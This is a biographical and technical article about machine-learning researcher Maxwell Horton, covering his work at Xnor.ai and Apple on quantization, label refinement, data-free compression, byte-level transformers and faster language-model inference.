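# Maxwell Horton: work on efficient neural networks and "The Illusion of Thinking"

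## Early career and Xnor.ai, to 2020

Maxwell Horton is a machine-learning researcher at Apple and the fourth of six authors of "The Illusion of Thinking", Apple's 2025 paper on language models that write out their reasoning. Most of Horton's published work, though, is about making neural networks more efficient, so that they run with less memory and arithmetic or train on less data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Accurate networks tend to be large, which makes them hard to put in a phone or a camera.

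Horton started in particle physics, as an undergraduate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In the doctoral thesis *Data-Constrained Model Compression*, Horton (2022) thanks "undergraduate advisor" Maria Spiropulu for the push towards a PhD. Caltech's repository, CaltechAUTHORS, has a report by Max Horton, Spiropulu and two others on setting up a maximum-likelihood fit, which looks for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The report is labelled as part of Caltech's 2012 summer research programme, but its record is dated 2011. Caltech's yearbook lists a Maxwell Christian Horton in the class of 2014, and the University of Washington library catalogues the thesis under the same full name.

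Horton studied computer science at the University of Washington under Ali Farhadi and Mohammad Rastegari and finished the PhD in June 2022. During the degree, Horton also worked at Xnor.ai, the Seattle start-up that the two advisers had founded. The thesis marks one chapter as work done at Apple, so Horton was there before completing the degree. On *Maxwell Horton's Webpage*, as of January 2026, Horton described the current job as senior machine learning researcher at Apple, building product prototypes and publishing research.

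### Why a doorbell needs a small network

At Xnor.ai, Horton built models for smart doorbells and home security cameras. A doorbell that has to tell a visitor from a cat can send its video to a server, or it can run the neural network itself, which makes it an edge device. Horton gives several reasons for running the network on the device. Streaming live video of a house over the internet is a security risk and uses a lot of bandwidth. Relying on a server also adds delay, and the device gets no answer if the connection drops.

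Even a modest neural network can be too large to keep running on cheap, battery-powered hardware. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) counted 61 million weights in AlexNet, an early and by then fairly modest image classifier. Those weights take up 249 megabytes, and the network performs 1.5 billion high-precision operations to classify a single picture.

Model compression covers any method that makes a trained network smaller or cheaper to run. Quantization does it by storing each number with fewer bits. Networks commonly use 32 bits per weight, so a switch to 8 bits cuts the storage to a quarter. The price is rounding error, and a small case shows where it comes from. For a number $x$ between −1 and 1, Rastegari and colleagues give the $k$-bit version as

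$$q_k(x) = 2\left(\frac{\mathrm{round}\left[(2^k-1)\,\frac{x+1}{2}\right]}{2^k-1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Three bits can represent eight values, spaced evenly from −1 to 1 in seven steps of about 0.286 each. For $x = 0.4$, the inner fraction is 0.7. Multiplying it by seven gives 4.9, which rounds to 5, so the network stores 0.4 as the value five steps up from −1, about 0.43. The error is at most half a step, which is about 0.14 with 3 bits and about 0.004 with 8 bits.

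Pruning removes weights from a network, either one at a time or in whole channels (a channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes). The fraction of weights removed is the network's sparsity. Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, which is usually larger and more accurate.

Xnor.ai's research dealt with convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Horton's later work also uses transformers, which take their input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or groups of bytes. Transformers combine information across tokens through attention, which scores how relevant tokens are to one another and updates each token with a mixture weighted by those scores. The standard design compares every token with every other, so doubling the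 length of the sequence roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

### Xnor.ai

Xnor.ai grew out of work on the most extreme form of quantization, which stores each weight in one bit. In XNOR-Net, Rastegari and colleagues replace each filter $W$ with $\alpha B$, where $B$ contains only the signs of the weights and $\alpha$ is the average of their absolute values. A filter with the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.7 becomes +1, −1, +1 and −1, all multiplied by 0.4. They show that no other choice of signs and scale comes closer to the original filter in squared error. Storage falls by a factor of about 32.

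A single training step changes a weight far too little to flip its sign. During training, the full-precision weights therefore stay in memory to accumulate these small changes, while the network computes its outputs with the signs. The full-precision weights are no longer needed after training.

Reducing the layer's inputs to signs as well saves more time. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, which is what the logic gate XNOR computes on bits. An ordinary processor can then compare bits and count matches instead of multiplying and adding, and it can compare 64 pairs in one clock cycle. In theory, this makes a typical layer about 62 times faster. Rastegari and colleagues measured a 58-fold speed-up for one convolution, excluding memory access time.

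The effect on accuracy depends on the network. Accuracy is usually measured on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of separate test images for which the model's first guess is right. AlexNet scored 56.6% at full precision and 56.8% with binary weights, but 44.2% when its inputs were binary too. AlexNet seems to be a favorable case. On the more modern ResNet-18, binary weights alone lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%, and adding binary inputs lowered it to 51.2%. Anyone hoping to sell such networks therefore had a strong reason to look for ways to improve accuracy without needing more computation or memory at run time.

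Farhadi and Rastegari, who both co-wrote XNOR-Net, founded Xnor.ai, as Ward-Foxton (2020) noted in *Apple Reportedly Acquires Xnor*. The company came out of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's start-up incubator in Seattle. Its own publicity gives 2017 as the founding year, while Bloomberg News' *Apple acquires artificial intelligence company Xnor.ai* (2020) gives 2016. It raised $2.6 million in seed money and then $12 million in a round led by Madrona Venture Group, according to the trade-press report *Apple acquires edge processing AI startup Xnor for 200M* (2020).

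Xnor.ai sold ready-made models to businesses and ran Ai2GO, a self-service platform for developers. It promised AI that could run on inexpensive devices without an internet connection. Its most visible product was probably person detection for Wyze's low-cost home cameras, which it stopped providing in November 2019. Horton says the job included image classification, object detection, segmentation, facial recognition and keyword spotting, and that some of the product work could not be made public.

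*Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai* (Reisinger, 2020) reported the sale in *Fortune* on 15 January 2020. The reported price of about $200 million came from GeekWire, a Seattle technology site. Apple did not comment on the figure and gave only its standard statement that it buys smaller companies from time to time.

Horton may well have joined Apple as part of this deal, but that is only a plausible inference. The thesis marks one chapter as completed at Xnor.ai and the next as completed at Apple, which fits. Horton's web page lists both jobs but not how one led to the other. Bloomberg News expected the employees who came with the purchase to work in Apple's Seattle offices, but named none of them.

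### Label Refinery

The chapter from Xnor.ai, *Label Refinery*, first appeared as a paper in May 2018 (Bagherinezhad, Horton and colleagues, 2018). It starts from a flaw in how people train image classifiers. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but the network usually trains on random crops of the photograph, some as small as 8% of its area, because varied crops make the training set harder to memorize. Every crop keeps the label of the full picture.

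One of their examples is a photograph of a Persian cat and a ball. A small crop may contain the ball and no cat, but standard training still labels it "Persian cat". They gave such a crop to a trained ResNet-50, a larger and more accurate network, which classified it as "golf ball". They proposed using a trained network's predictions as labels. The first network, the only one trained on the original labels, assigns each crop a probability for every category. A second network trains on those probabilities and can then label crops for a third.

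For a crop $z$, write $p^{t-1}_c(z)$ for the probability that the previous network gives to category $c$, and $p^t_c(z)$ for the probability from the network now in training. The new network minimizes

$$\tilde{L}_t(z) = -\sum_c p^{t-1}_c(z)\,\log p^t_c(z)$$

Suppose the teacher gives a crop a probability of 0.8 for "golf ball" and 0.2 for "Persian cat". A student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.50 (with natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A student that splits evenly between the two has a loss of 0.69. One that gives "golf ball" 0.99 and "Persian cat" 0.01 has a loss of 0.93, so overconfidence raises the loss even when the student's first guess matches the teacher's. With the original label, the loss would depend only on the probability of "Persian cat", and the student would be trained to classify a picture of a ball as a cat.

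This is knowledge distillation, which was already well known in 2018. Bagherinezhad and colleagues added the labelling of each crop, the repetition over several generations, and the finding that a network's labels can be useful for training a fresh copy of the same architecture. In their implementation, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 57.93% to 59.97%, 60.87%, 61.22% and 61.37% over four rounds of training on labels from the previous copy, by which point the gains had nearly stopped. Extra training time does not explain the rise, because accuracy did not improve further when they trained models for the same total number of passes through the data without new labels.

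A different teacher helped much more, though a more accurate one was not always better.

| Teacher | Teacher's top-1 accuracy | AlexNet's top-1 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original labels) | – | 57.93% |
| VGG16 | 70.1% | 60.78% |
| MobileNet | 68.53% | 65.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 66.28% |

VGG16 is more accurate than MobileNet on test images but is a far worse teacher. Bagherinezhad and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. VGG16 is a very large network and has partly memorized the training photographs. When given a crop from one of them, it tends to return the label of the full picture, which is the error the method is meant to remove. MobileNet, a compact design for phones, has memorized less and responds more to what the crop contains. Test accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it is measured on new pictures, while the teacher labels crops of pictures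 it trained on. The explanation is convincing, but the researchers could not check it directly because nobody has correct labels for millions of random crops.

They tested separately how much of the gain came from using probabilities and how much from labelling each crop. When all crops of a photograph shared one set of ResNet-50 probabilities, based on its central part, AlexNet reached 63.55%. When each crop was labelled separately but with only the teacher's top guess, AlexNet reached 64.41%. Probabilities for each crop gave the full 66.28%, so both changes help, though their gains partly overlap. Accuracy rose to 67.2% when they also trained on crops altered slightly to increase the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs as much as possible.

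The method suits a company like Xnor.ai because all the extra computation happens during training, and the finished network is the same size and runs at the same speed as before. MobileNet's accuracy rose from 68.53% to 73.39% with the ResNet-50 teacher. A ResNet-50 with XNOR-Net's binary layers rose from 63.1% to 70.34%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost to binarization. The full-precision ResNet-50 gained only 0.8 points when it served as its own teacher. Several of the team's starting models were weaker than the published versions, so some of the larger gains shrink when measured against those versions. MobileNet's original figure was 70.6%, which reduces its improvement from 4.9 points to 2.8, still a good gain from changing only the labels.

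The same four people later appear as inventors on two US patents titled "Image classification through label progression", issued in 2024 and 2025. The *Maxwell Christian Horton* page on Patent Leaderboard, a commercial index, lists six patents in all, five under Apple and one under Xnor.ai.

The 2018 paper addresses the problem of bad labels. By 2022 Horton was presenting the same experiments as a solution to missing labels, for a company that wants a smaller version of a trained model but has only unlabelled pictures, perhaps because it can't legally use the original dataset. The method suits that situation, since the student needs no labels of its own. The experiments only partly test this use, because the students learned from the same ImageNet photographs as their teachers, and a company without the original data would have to use other pictures.

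## Compressing networks without data at Apple, 2020 to 2022

Horton argues in the thesis that researchers compressing a network often lack its training data, and that the computing power a device can give the network often varies. Research on compression usually assumes otherwise. Privacy law may stop a company from sharing a dataset, publishers sometimes withdraw one, and a third party may have trained the model. Missing data is a problem because most methods damage a network when they compress it, then repair the damage by retraining on the original data. The computing power a phone can spare changes with its battery and with whatever else it is running.

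Label Refinery dealt with missing labels but still needed images. One of the two Apple projects in Horton's thesis compresses a network without any data. The other trains a network that a device can compress later, as many times as needed.

### One layer at a time

In *Layer-Wise Data-Free CNN Compression* (2020), Horton, Jin and colleagues split the compression problem into one small problem per layer. If each compressed layer gives nearly the same outputs as the original layer, the whole compressed network should too, provided the errors stay small as they pass from layer to layer.

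Their method first has to deal with batch normalization, a step that follows most layers in convolutional networks and keeps the numbers in a convenient range. For each channel, it subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ then outputs

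$$y = \gamma\,\frac{Wx + b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Doubling $W$, $b$ and $\mu$ while halving $\gamma$ leaves $y$ unchanged. The size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of its importance, which is a problem for pruning methods that remove the smallest weights. Since all these values are fixed after training, the researchers fold them into the layer, so the weights become $\gamma W/\sigma$ and the bias becomes $\gamma(b-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$.

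Neighbouring layers have the same problem. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the weights that produce a channel can be made ten times larger and the weights applied to it in the next layer ten times smaller without changing the network's output. The researchers rescale each channel so that its largest weight is the same on both sides. If the largest weights are 0.02 and 2, both become 0.2. This also helps quantization, because all the weights in a layer share one set of evenly spaced values. In a layer whose weights run from −2 to 2, those values are about 0.13 apart at 5 bits, so a channel with no weight above 0.02 would lose nearly all its detail. The rescaling comes from an earlier method, Data-Free Quantization. Horton's team added correction factors so that it also works with other activation functions.

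The researchers next generate artificial inputs. Batch normalization brings each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before it applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so its outputs have a mean of $\beta$ and a standard deviation of $\gamma$. These parameters therefore provide a rough record of what each layer used to receive. The researchers save them before the folding step, draw random values from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and pass the values through the activation function. The results are about the right size in each channel, though they look nothing like a photograph.

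Finally, they compress each layer using these inputs. For quantization, they choose the range of activations (the numbers that flow between layers) that the available bits will cover. Widening the range cuts off fewer extreme values but makes the steps between values coarser. They try 100 settings for each end of the range and keep the pair with the smallest squared error, which requires no training. For pruning, they train each layer of the copy to reproduce the original layer's outputs while a rising threshold sets more and more of the copy's weights to zero.

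Competing methods generate whole images. DeepInversion starts from noise and adjusts it until the images look realistic and match the network's batch-normalization statistics, while Adversarial Knowledge Distillation trains a second network to generate images. Both send corrections backwards through the entire network, which requires holding intermediate results for every layer in memory, whereas the layer-wise method works on one layer at a time. In the team's tests, DeepInversion took 492,000 seconds, more than five days, to generate its images. On Apple's research site, Horton and colleagues report that their method uses 14 to 450 times fewer arithmetic operations than comparable methods. They wanted it to be light enough for a phone or camera to compress its own network.

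### How well it works

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for two networks, with the best competing method at each setting.

| Bits | MobileNetV2, layer-wise | MobileNetV2, best rival | ResNet18, layer-wise | ResNet18, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.50% | 70.16% | 68.67% | 67.72% |
| 6 | 66.97% | 63.06% | 63.72% | 62.86% |
| 5 | 56.33% | 27.83% | 35.47% | 43.64% |
| 4 | 8.23% | 0.49% | 0.88% | 10.64% |

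At 8 bits the methods perform about equally. The layer-wise method has its largest advantage on MobileNetV2 at 5 bits, where it scores twice as high as the next best method. On ResNet18 at 5 bits it scores lower than AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down, and lower than Adversarial Knowledge Distillation, at 41.41%. At 4 bits it scores below 10% on every network the team tried, and 6 bits looks like the practical minimum.

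AdaRound normally uses a small sample of real data, but in this comparison it used the team's random inputs. The team also scored it at the end of training, although its accuracy on ResNet18 had peaked earlier. Horton gives the peaks in an appendix: 67.64% at 8 bits, compared with a final score of 56.24%, and 51.53% at 5 bits, compared with 43.64%. Scoring the end of training is fair for this problem, since someone without data can't tell when to stop, but it means that much of AdaRound's deficit on ResNet18 at 8 bits comes from unstable training.

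When pruning had reduced MobileNetV1's accuracy to 50%, the team's method had removed 60% of the weights, compared with 40% for simply deleting the smallest weights across the network. The image-generating methods, which take more computation, could do better still, but many of their runs ended with poor accuracy, and a user without data couldn't detect this. The layer-wise method offers a partial check. When the team quantized networks with it, a smaller layer-by-layer error always came with higher accuracy, so a user could compare settings by the error alone. For pruning, the relationship was noisier on ResNet18.

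All research on this problem has a weakness, because the researchers do have the data. They develop their methods with ImageNet at hand and can see which choices work. To remedy this, Horton proposes a blind competition in which contestants would compress a model without knowing what dataset it was trained on, or even what kind of input it takes.

### A network that shrinks on demand

A device could store several networks of different sizes and switch between them, but that takes up storage, and loading a new network takes time. Horton worked on an alternative that builds on a result about averaging networks. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks with the same architecture usually produces a network no better than an untrained one. In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) avoided this by training both sets of weights together. At each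 step, they pick a random point on the straight line between the two sets, measure the error of the network at that point, and use that error to adjust both sets. After one training run, every point on the line is an accurate network. Mitchell Wortsman, the first author, did the work as an intern at Apple, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Nunez, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *LCS* (short for "Learning Compressible Subspaces"), made one end of such a line good at full size and the other good under heavy compression. Elvis Nunez, also an Apple intern, and Horton contributed equally. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the two sets of weights, the network at position $a$ is

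$$w(a) = a\,w_1 + (1-a)\,w_2$$

The same number $a$ sets the amount of compression. In the version that prunes individual weights, the method removes a fraction $1-a$ of the weights in each layer except the first and last, starting with the smallest. At $a = 0.25$, it mixes $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the ratio one to three and then prunes 75% of the result. For example, if a layer has four weights, where $w_1$ is (0.8, −0.4, 0.6, −0.2) and $w_2$ is (0.4, 0.2, −0.4, 0.4), the mixture is (0.5, 0.05, −0.15, 0.25), and only the 0.5 remains after pruning.

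Training follows the same steps. The researchers pick a value of $a$, mix, prune, measure the error of the pruned network and correct both ends of the line. They phase in the pruning over the first 80% of training. In the version they published in 2023, Nunez and colleagues describe how software on a device checks the free memory or processor load, picks a compression level and works out the matching $a$. Changing the level takes little computation compared with classifying a single picture, because mixing and pruning handle each weight about once, while a convolutional layer applies each weight at every position in the image.

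The line requires two copies of the weights, which is a lot for a small device to store. The team therefore also trained a single-point version, with one set of weights that has to work at every level of pruning. It takes up no more space than an ordinary network.

Neither version could use batch normalization, which had made the layer-wise method possible. Batch normalization stores means and variances from training. Pruning changes the values passing through the network, so the stored statistics no longer match them. The team measured this mismatch on a small network and found that accuracy fell as the mismatch grew. Earlier methods recalculated the statistics for each compression level or stored a separate set for each, which meant choosing the levels in advance. Nunez and colleagues switched to group normalization, which computes the mean and variance from each input instead of storing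 them.

The next table shows the thesis's results for ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet, along with that of an ordinary network trained for one fixed level, with 90% of the weights pruned in each prunable layer.

| Weights pruned, whole network | Line | Single point | Trained for 90% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.94% | 69.25% | 58.21% |
| 47.8% | 66.49% | 69.12% | 58.21% |
| 83.6% | 63.20% | 64.53% | 66.44% |
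| 88.4% | 60.96% | 60.36% | 29.93% |
| 90.8% | 58.44% | 55.58% | 0.24% |
| 93.2% | 56.83% | 41.48% | 0.10% |

The fixed network does well near the pruning level it was trained for and is useless a little beyond it. The adaptable networks lose accuracy gradually. Nunez and colleagues describe their accuracy at each level as comparable to that of a network made for that level. This is roughly right for the line but overstates the accuracy of the single point. A standard ResNet18 scores 70.72% unpruned, and a network trained for the heaviest pruning in the table scores 61.33%. The line scores 4 to 5 percentage points lower at both extremes. The single point scores 1.5 percentage points lower when unpruned and 20 lower at the heaviest pruning.

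Deleting scattered weights saves time only on specialized hardware, but removing whole channels also speeds up a network on an ordinary computer. Horton reports that on a 2019 MacBook Pro, removing 93% of ResNet18's weights this way cut the time per run from 46 to 6 milliseconds, while the single-point version's accuracy fell from 63.32% to 44.62%. Universal Slimming, an earlier method, dropped from 58.91% to 8.34%, but it was designed to have its batch-normalization statistics recalculated, which the team didn't allow. Even without pruning, the single-point version's accuracy is more than 7 points below a standard ResNet18's, so the flexibility lowers accuracy substantially in this case.

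The approach also works for quantization. At 4 bits, the line version of ResNet18 scores 56.96%, whereas the layer-wise method left the same architecture at 0.88%. The line version does better because it was trained on the original data. Only the later compression needs no data, so the method can't help someone who receives an already trained network from elsewhere.

### What came of it

Nearly all of these tests used image classifiers of the period, mostly convolutional ones. Horton also tried a few vision transformers in the thesis. Pruning individual weights worked on them, but removing whole channels did not give high accuracy. *Data-Free Dynamic Compression of CNNs for Tractable Efficiency* (2023) addressed together the two problems Horton had worked on, for convolutional networks, with a module that finds redundant channels while the network runs. The module needs no data or training,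 and the user can change the compression ratio in real time.

Horton also worked on data-free compression of language models. He was third author of *SeedLM* (Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), which lists both the layer-wise method and Learning Compressible Subspaces as earlier data-free work. SeedLM uses a quite different method, replacing each small block of weights with a seed for a pseudo-random number generator and a few coefficients, chosen so that combining the generated numbers approximates the original block. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, kept about 97.9% of its accuracy on average across the test tasks. Accuracy had collapsed at 4 bits in the 2020 work, but the tasks aren't equivalent, because SeedLM compresses only the weights, while the layer-wise method also quantized the activations.

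The later work most similar to the 2020 paper comes from outside Apple. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) improved on SeedLM by using more bits for the weights that matter most. They matched the language-modelling performance of their own reimplementation of SeedLM with 3 to 6% fewer bits. To judge which weights matter, they estimated the size of each layer's inputs from the scale factors in the model's normalization layers. Horton and colleagues had drawn much the same inference from batch normalization. Ren and colleagues cite them as earlier data-free work but don't credit them with this step, so they may well have arrived at it separately.

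## Raw file bytes and faster language models, 2023 to 2026

A photograph on a phone is a file, stored as a long string of bytes that software normally decodes into a grid of colour values before a neural network can use it. Sound recordings need different preparation, often a conversion into frequencies. Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) tested in *Bytes Are All You Need* whether a network could skip this preparation and classify a file from its bytes alone. Horton led the project, with Sachin Mehta of Apple and the two PhD advisers, Farhadi and Rastegari. Their model, ByteFormer, is a transformer with the same internal dimensions as a small standard vision transformer.

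### One picture through ByteFormer

An uncompressed TIFF image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, at one byte each. That makes 150,528 bytes, or 150,668 with the file's header. ByteFormer replaces each byte with a list of 192 learned numbers, using one list for each of the 256 values a byte can have. A strided convolution then combines every window of 32 neighbouring bytes into one token, with each window starting 16 bytes after the last, which produces 9,415 tokens. A standard vision transformer cuts the decoded picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so it has only 196 tokens.

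With 9,415 tokens, ordinary attention would compare about 89 million pairs in a layer, some 2,300 times as many as with 196 tokens. The team tried it and ran out of memory. ByteFormer instead divides the sequence into windows of 128 tokens and compares tokens only within a window. The windows shift from layer to layer so that information can pass between them. The model also halves the sequence six times over its 12 layers, which leaves about 147 tokens. It averages these and converts the average into a score for each ImageNet category.

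| Input | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| TIFF | 77.33% |
| The same colour values without a header | 77.06% |
| PNG | 74.94% |
| JPEG | 65.92% |
| Decoded picture, vision transformer (published result) | 72.20% |
| Decoded picture, vision transformer (team's own training) | 74.35% |

ByteFormer's advertised gain is 5 percentage points over the published vision transformer, but only 3 points over the version the team trained themselves. Even the smaller gain probably comes from the longer input sequence rather than from anything special about bytes. When the team cut the decoded pictures into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 784 tokens, the vision transformer scored 77.44% with less than a third of ByteFormer's computation.

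JPEG is harder for ByteFormer because of how it compresses images. In a TIFF file, a byte of 255 always means full brightness for one colour of one pixel. JPEG converts the picture into frequencies, rounds them and stores the results with a Huffman code, which uses short strings of bits for common values and long ones for rare values. These strings can start or end in the middle of a byte, so a byte's meaning depends on its neighbours. ByteFormer initially represents a given byte value with the same 192 numbers wherever it occurs, so its later layers have to use the surrounding bytes to determine its meaning. A JPEG also has fewer bytes, about 48,600 here, and they are harder to merge without losing information. Combining 8 bytes at a time instead of 32 raised accuracy from 60.86% to 65.92%.

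It is still surprising that the model can do anything with JPEGs. Horton and colleagues showed that it doesn't just learn how often each byte value occurs in different kinds of picture. When they shuffled the bytes at random in both training and testing, accuracy fell to 3.06%. Reversing the whole file made almost no difference, since neighbouring bytes stay neighbours. The score for PNG falls between those for TIFF and JPEG. PNG files store offsets between neighbouring pixels, with occasional bytes of settings in between. The team saved its PNG files without the format's usual compression, so the score may not apply to ordinary files.

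ByteFormer also works on sound with the same design. Using the training settings the team had chosen for pictures, it sorted one-second recordings of spoken commands into 12 classes with 95.80% accuracy on uncompressed WAV files, according to the results table (the abstract gives 95.42%). The team calls this comparable to the 98.7% of the best specialized model, but ByteFormer makes about three times as many errors. Its best score on MP3 files was 89.19%. A single network trained on both pictures and sound reached 76.64% on pictures and 90.08% on speech, with no input indicating whether a file was a picture or a recording.

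### What the bytes cost

ByteFormer is small, but it is efficient only compared with other general-purpose models. It has 8.8 million weights and needs 23.74 billion arithmetic operations per picture. Perceiver IO, an earlier model for many kinds of input, has 62.3 million weights, needs 407 billion operations per picture, and scores lower on ImageNet, at 72.70%. A version of Perceiver IO that first processes pictures with convolutions reaches 82.10%.

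Because of its long input sequence, ByteFormer needs far more computation than an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. The vision transformer needs 1.26 billion operations and classifies 6,885 pictures a second on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), while ByteFormer classifies 373. Decoding a picture takes little computation, so anyone who only wants to classify pictures gains nothing by skipping it. Horton and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a test of whether learning from bytes is feasible.

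The method still requires decoding during training. The software decodes each file, crops or otherwise alters the picture, and saves it again in the chosen format, because the alterations matter for accuracy. The team also trained a separate network for each format, so a user with a folder of mixed files would have to convert them first or keep several networks.

ByteFormer may have a more practical use in home cameras, the product Horton had worked on at Xnor.ai. Someone who breaks into a camera system could see the pictures on their way to the network, so the team scrambled the byte values with a fixed secret substitution, for example turning every 17 into a 203. ByteFormer can adjust to this exactly by reordering its table of 256 lists. With random noise added to hide flat areas such as sky, it still scored 76.31%, while a vision transformer scored 43.84% on the same scrambled pictures.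 In another test, a hypothetical camera kept only 10% of the colour values and discarded their positions, and accuracy stayed at about 71%. Neither scheme is proper encryption, and the researchers claim no formal guarantee of privacy. An attacker with many scrambled pictures could probably learn a lot from how often each value occurs.

ByteFormer removes the need to decode picture and sound files, but later byte-level models have other aims. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024), for instance, replaces a language model's fixed vocabulary by grouping the bytes of plain text into patches whose length depends on how predictable the next byte is.

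### CatLIP and OpenELM

In April 2024 Horton was a co-author of two projects that Mehta led. *CatLIP* (Mehta, Horton and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster way to train image models on captioned pictures from the web. The usual method, CLIP, trains one network for pictures and another for text, and compares every picture in a batch with every caption. CatLIP picks out the nouns in each caption, looks them up in the dictionary database WordNet and trains only an image network, to predict which nouns go with the picture. This made training 2.7 times faster. Image networks trained by the two methods both scored 49.9 on the standard measure of object detection. Because a CatLIP model has no text network, it can't match pictures to arbitrary sentences as CLIP can. Horton was second of eight authors.

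*OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of language models with 270 million to 3 billion weights. Horton was fourth of its eleven authors. The models' layers vary in size, whereas most language models repeat one layer design throughout. In the 1.1-billion-weight model, the first layer has 16 attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side) and the last has 32. The part of each layer that processes tokens individually also widens eightfold from first to last. This model averaged 45.93% over five tests, compared with 43.57% for OLMo, an open model of about the same size trained on twice as much text. But it was slower, generating 92 tokens a second on a desktop graphics card to OLMo's 203, largely because OpenELM has more normalization steps and the team had implemented them simply. Mehta designed the architecture, and the contribution list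 credits Horton with work on evaluation, on fine-tuning methods that adjust only a few weights, and on maintaining the code.

### KV Prediction

In *KV Prediction for Improved Time to First Token*, Horton, Cao and colleagues (2024) then used OpenELM to try to shorten the wait between sending a prompt to a language model and getting the first word of the answer. This wait is noticeable when the model runs on a laptop.

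In each layer of a language model, every token has a key, which the model uses to compute how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The model stores these in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It has to fill the cache for the entire prompt before it produces its first output token, and the time this takes is called the time to first token. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the largest OpenELM took 4.8 seconds to produce the first token on an Apple laptop's main processor and 0.4 seconds to produce the second, so the prompt accounts for 92% of the time for a two-token answer.

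KV Prediction gives the prompt to a smaller, auxiliary model:

1. The auxiliary model processes the prompt and fills its own cache.
2. A set of learned linear maps, one for each layer of the large model, converts this cache into an estimate of the large model's cache.
3. The large model produces the first token using the estimated cache and then carries on alone.

The two models usually have different numbers of layers. When a 20-layer auxiliary model is paired with a 28-layer large model, each of its first eight layers supplies two neighbouring layers of the large model, and the other twelve supply one each. The linear maps take little computation. The auxiliary model is not used after the first token, so the large model generates the rest of the answer at its usual speed.

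Training leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts the auxiliary model and the maps to minimize

$$L = L_B + L_A + \frac{1}{n}L_C$$

Here $L_B$ is the large model's error in predicting the next token from the estimated cache, $L_A$ is the auxiliary model's own prediction error, and $L_C$ is the absolute difference between the estimated and true caches, summed over the large model's $n$ layers. $L_C$ matters most for making the two models compatible. In an early test, adding it raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 8.95% to 17.38%. Horton and colleagues used 64 data-centre GPUs for 70,000 training steps, even though they started from models that were already trained.

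The next table shows the results for the 1.1-billion-weight OpenELM on TriviaQA. LazyLLM, the strongest competing method, skips prompt tokens that seem unimportant.

| Method | Time to first token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 5.59 s | 23.57% |
| KV Prediction, auxiliary with 75% of the large model's layers | 4.63 s | 20.73% |
| LazyLLM, one of its faster settings | 3.36 s | 16.25% |
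| KV Prediction, auxiliary with 50% of the layers | 3.33 s | 17.59% |
| KV Prediction, auxiliary with 450 million weights | 3.17 s | 16.09% |
| 450-million-weight model alone | 2.58 s | 10.97% |

The 450-million-weight auxiliary cut the wait by 43% but lost about a third of the correct answers. That is a large loss, though the result was still far better than using the small model alone. The lead over LazyLLM was modest at similar speeds. On code completion, adding the large model helped less. With the 450-million-weight auxiliary, 10.12% of first attempts were correct, against 8.85% for that model alone. With a 270-million-weight auxiliary, the combination did slightly worse than the small model alone.

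The timings also need some caution because the team processed 64 prompts at once, each about 59 tokens long, while a phone normally handles one prompt from one user. The device also has to keep both models in memory for as long as the method is in use, whereas Label Refinery needs its teacher only during training.

### SeedLM and later work

KV Prediction shortens only the wait for the first token. After that, a language model has to fetch its weights from memory for each new token, and the processor is often idle while they arrive. SeedLM, the data-free compression method from 2024, uses that idle time to rebuild approximate weights from their seeds and coefficients.

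The generator is a shift register, a row of bits that moves along by one place at each step while a simple rule supplies the new bit. With three bits and the rule "the new bit is 1 if the last two bits differ", 100 becomes 010, then 101, 110, 111, 011 and 001, before it returns to 100. The sequence looks random, but anyone who knows the starting value, or seed, can reproduce it. Shafipour and colleagues use 16 bits, which gives 65,535 possible seeds, and rescale the numbers to lie between −1 and 1. For a block $w$ of eight weights, a seed $s$ generates a table $U(s)$ with eight rows and three columns, and the method looks for three coefficients $t$ such that

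$$w \approx U(s)\,t$$

It tries every seed, calculates the best coefficients for each, rounds them, and keeps the combination with the smallest error. The seed takes 16 bits, the three coefficients take 4 bits each, and their shared scale takes 4 bits. Eight weights therefore take 32 bits, or 4 bits per weight, down from 16 bits per weight in the original.

At 4 bits, Llama 3 70B averaged 78.06% over five tests with SeedLM and 72.34% with AWQ, a popular method that requires sample data. At 3 bits the difference was larger, 74.68% against 61.35%. This model was the most favourable case for SeedLM, and AWQ was slightly ahead at 4 bits on Llama 2 70B and the smallest Llama 3. The researchers ran AWQ with one scale per channel because finer scales would have added about a quarter of a bit per weight. The results might well have been closer if both methods had been allowed this extra storage.

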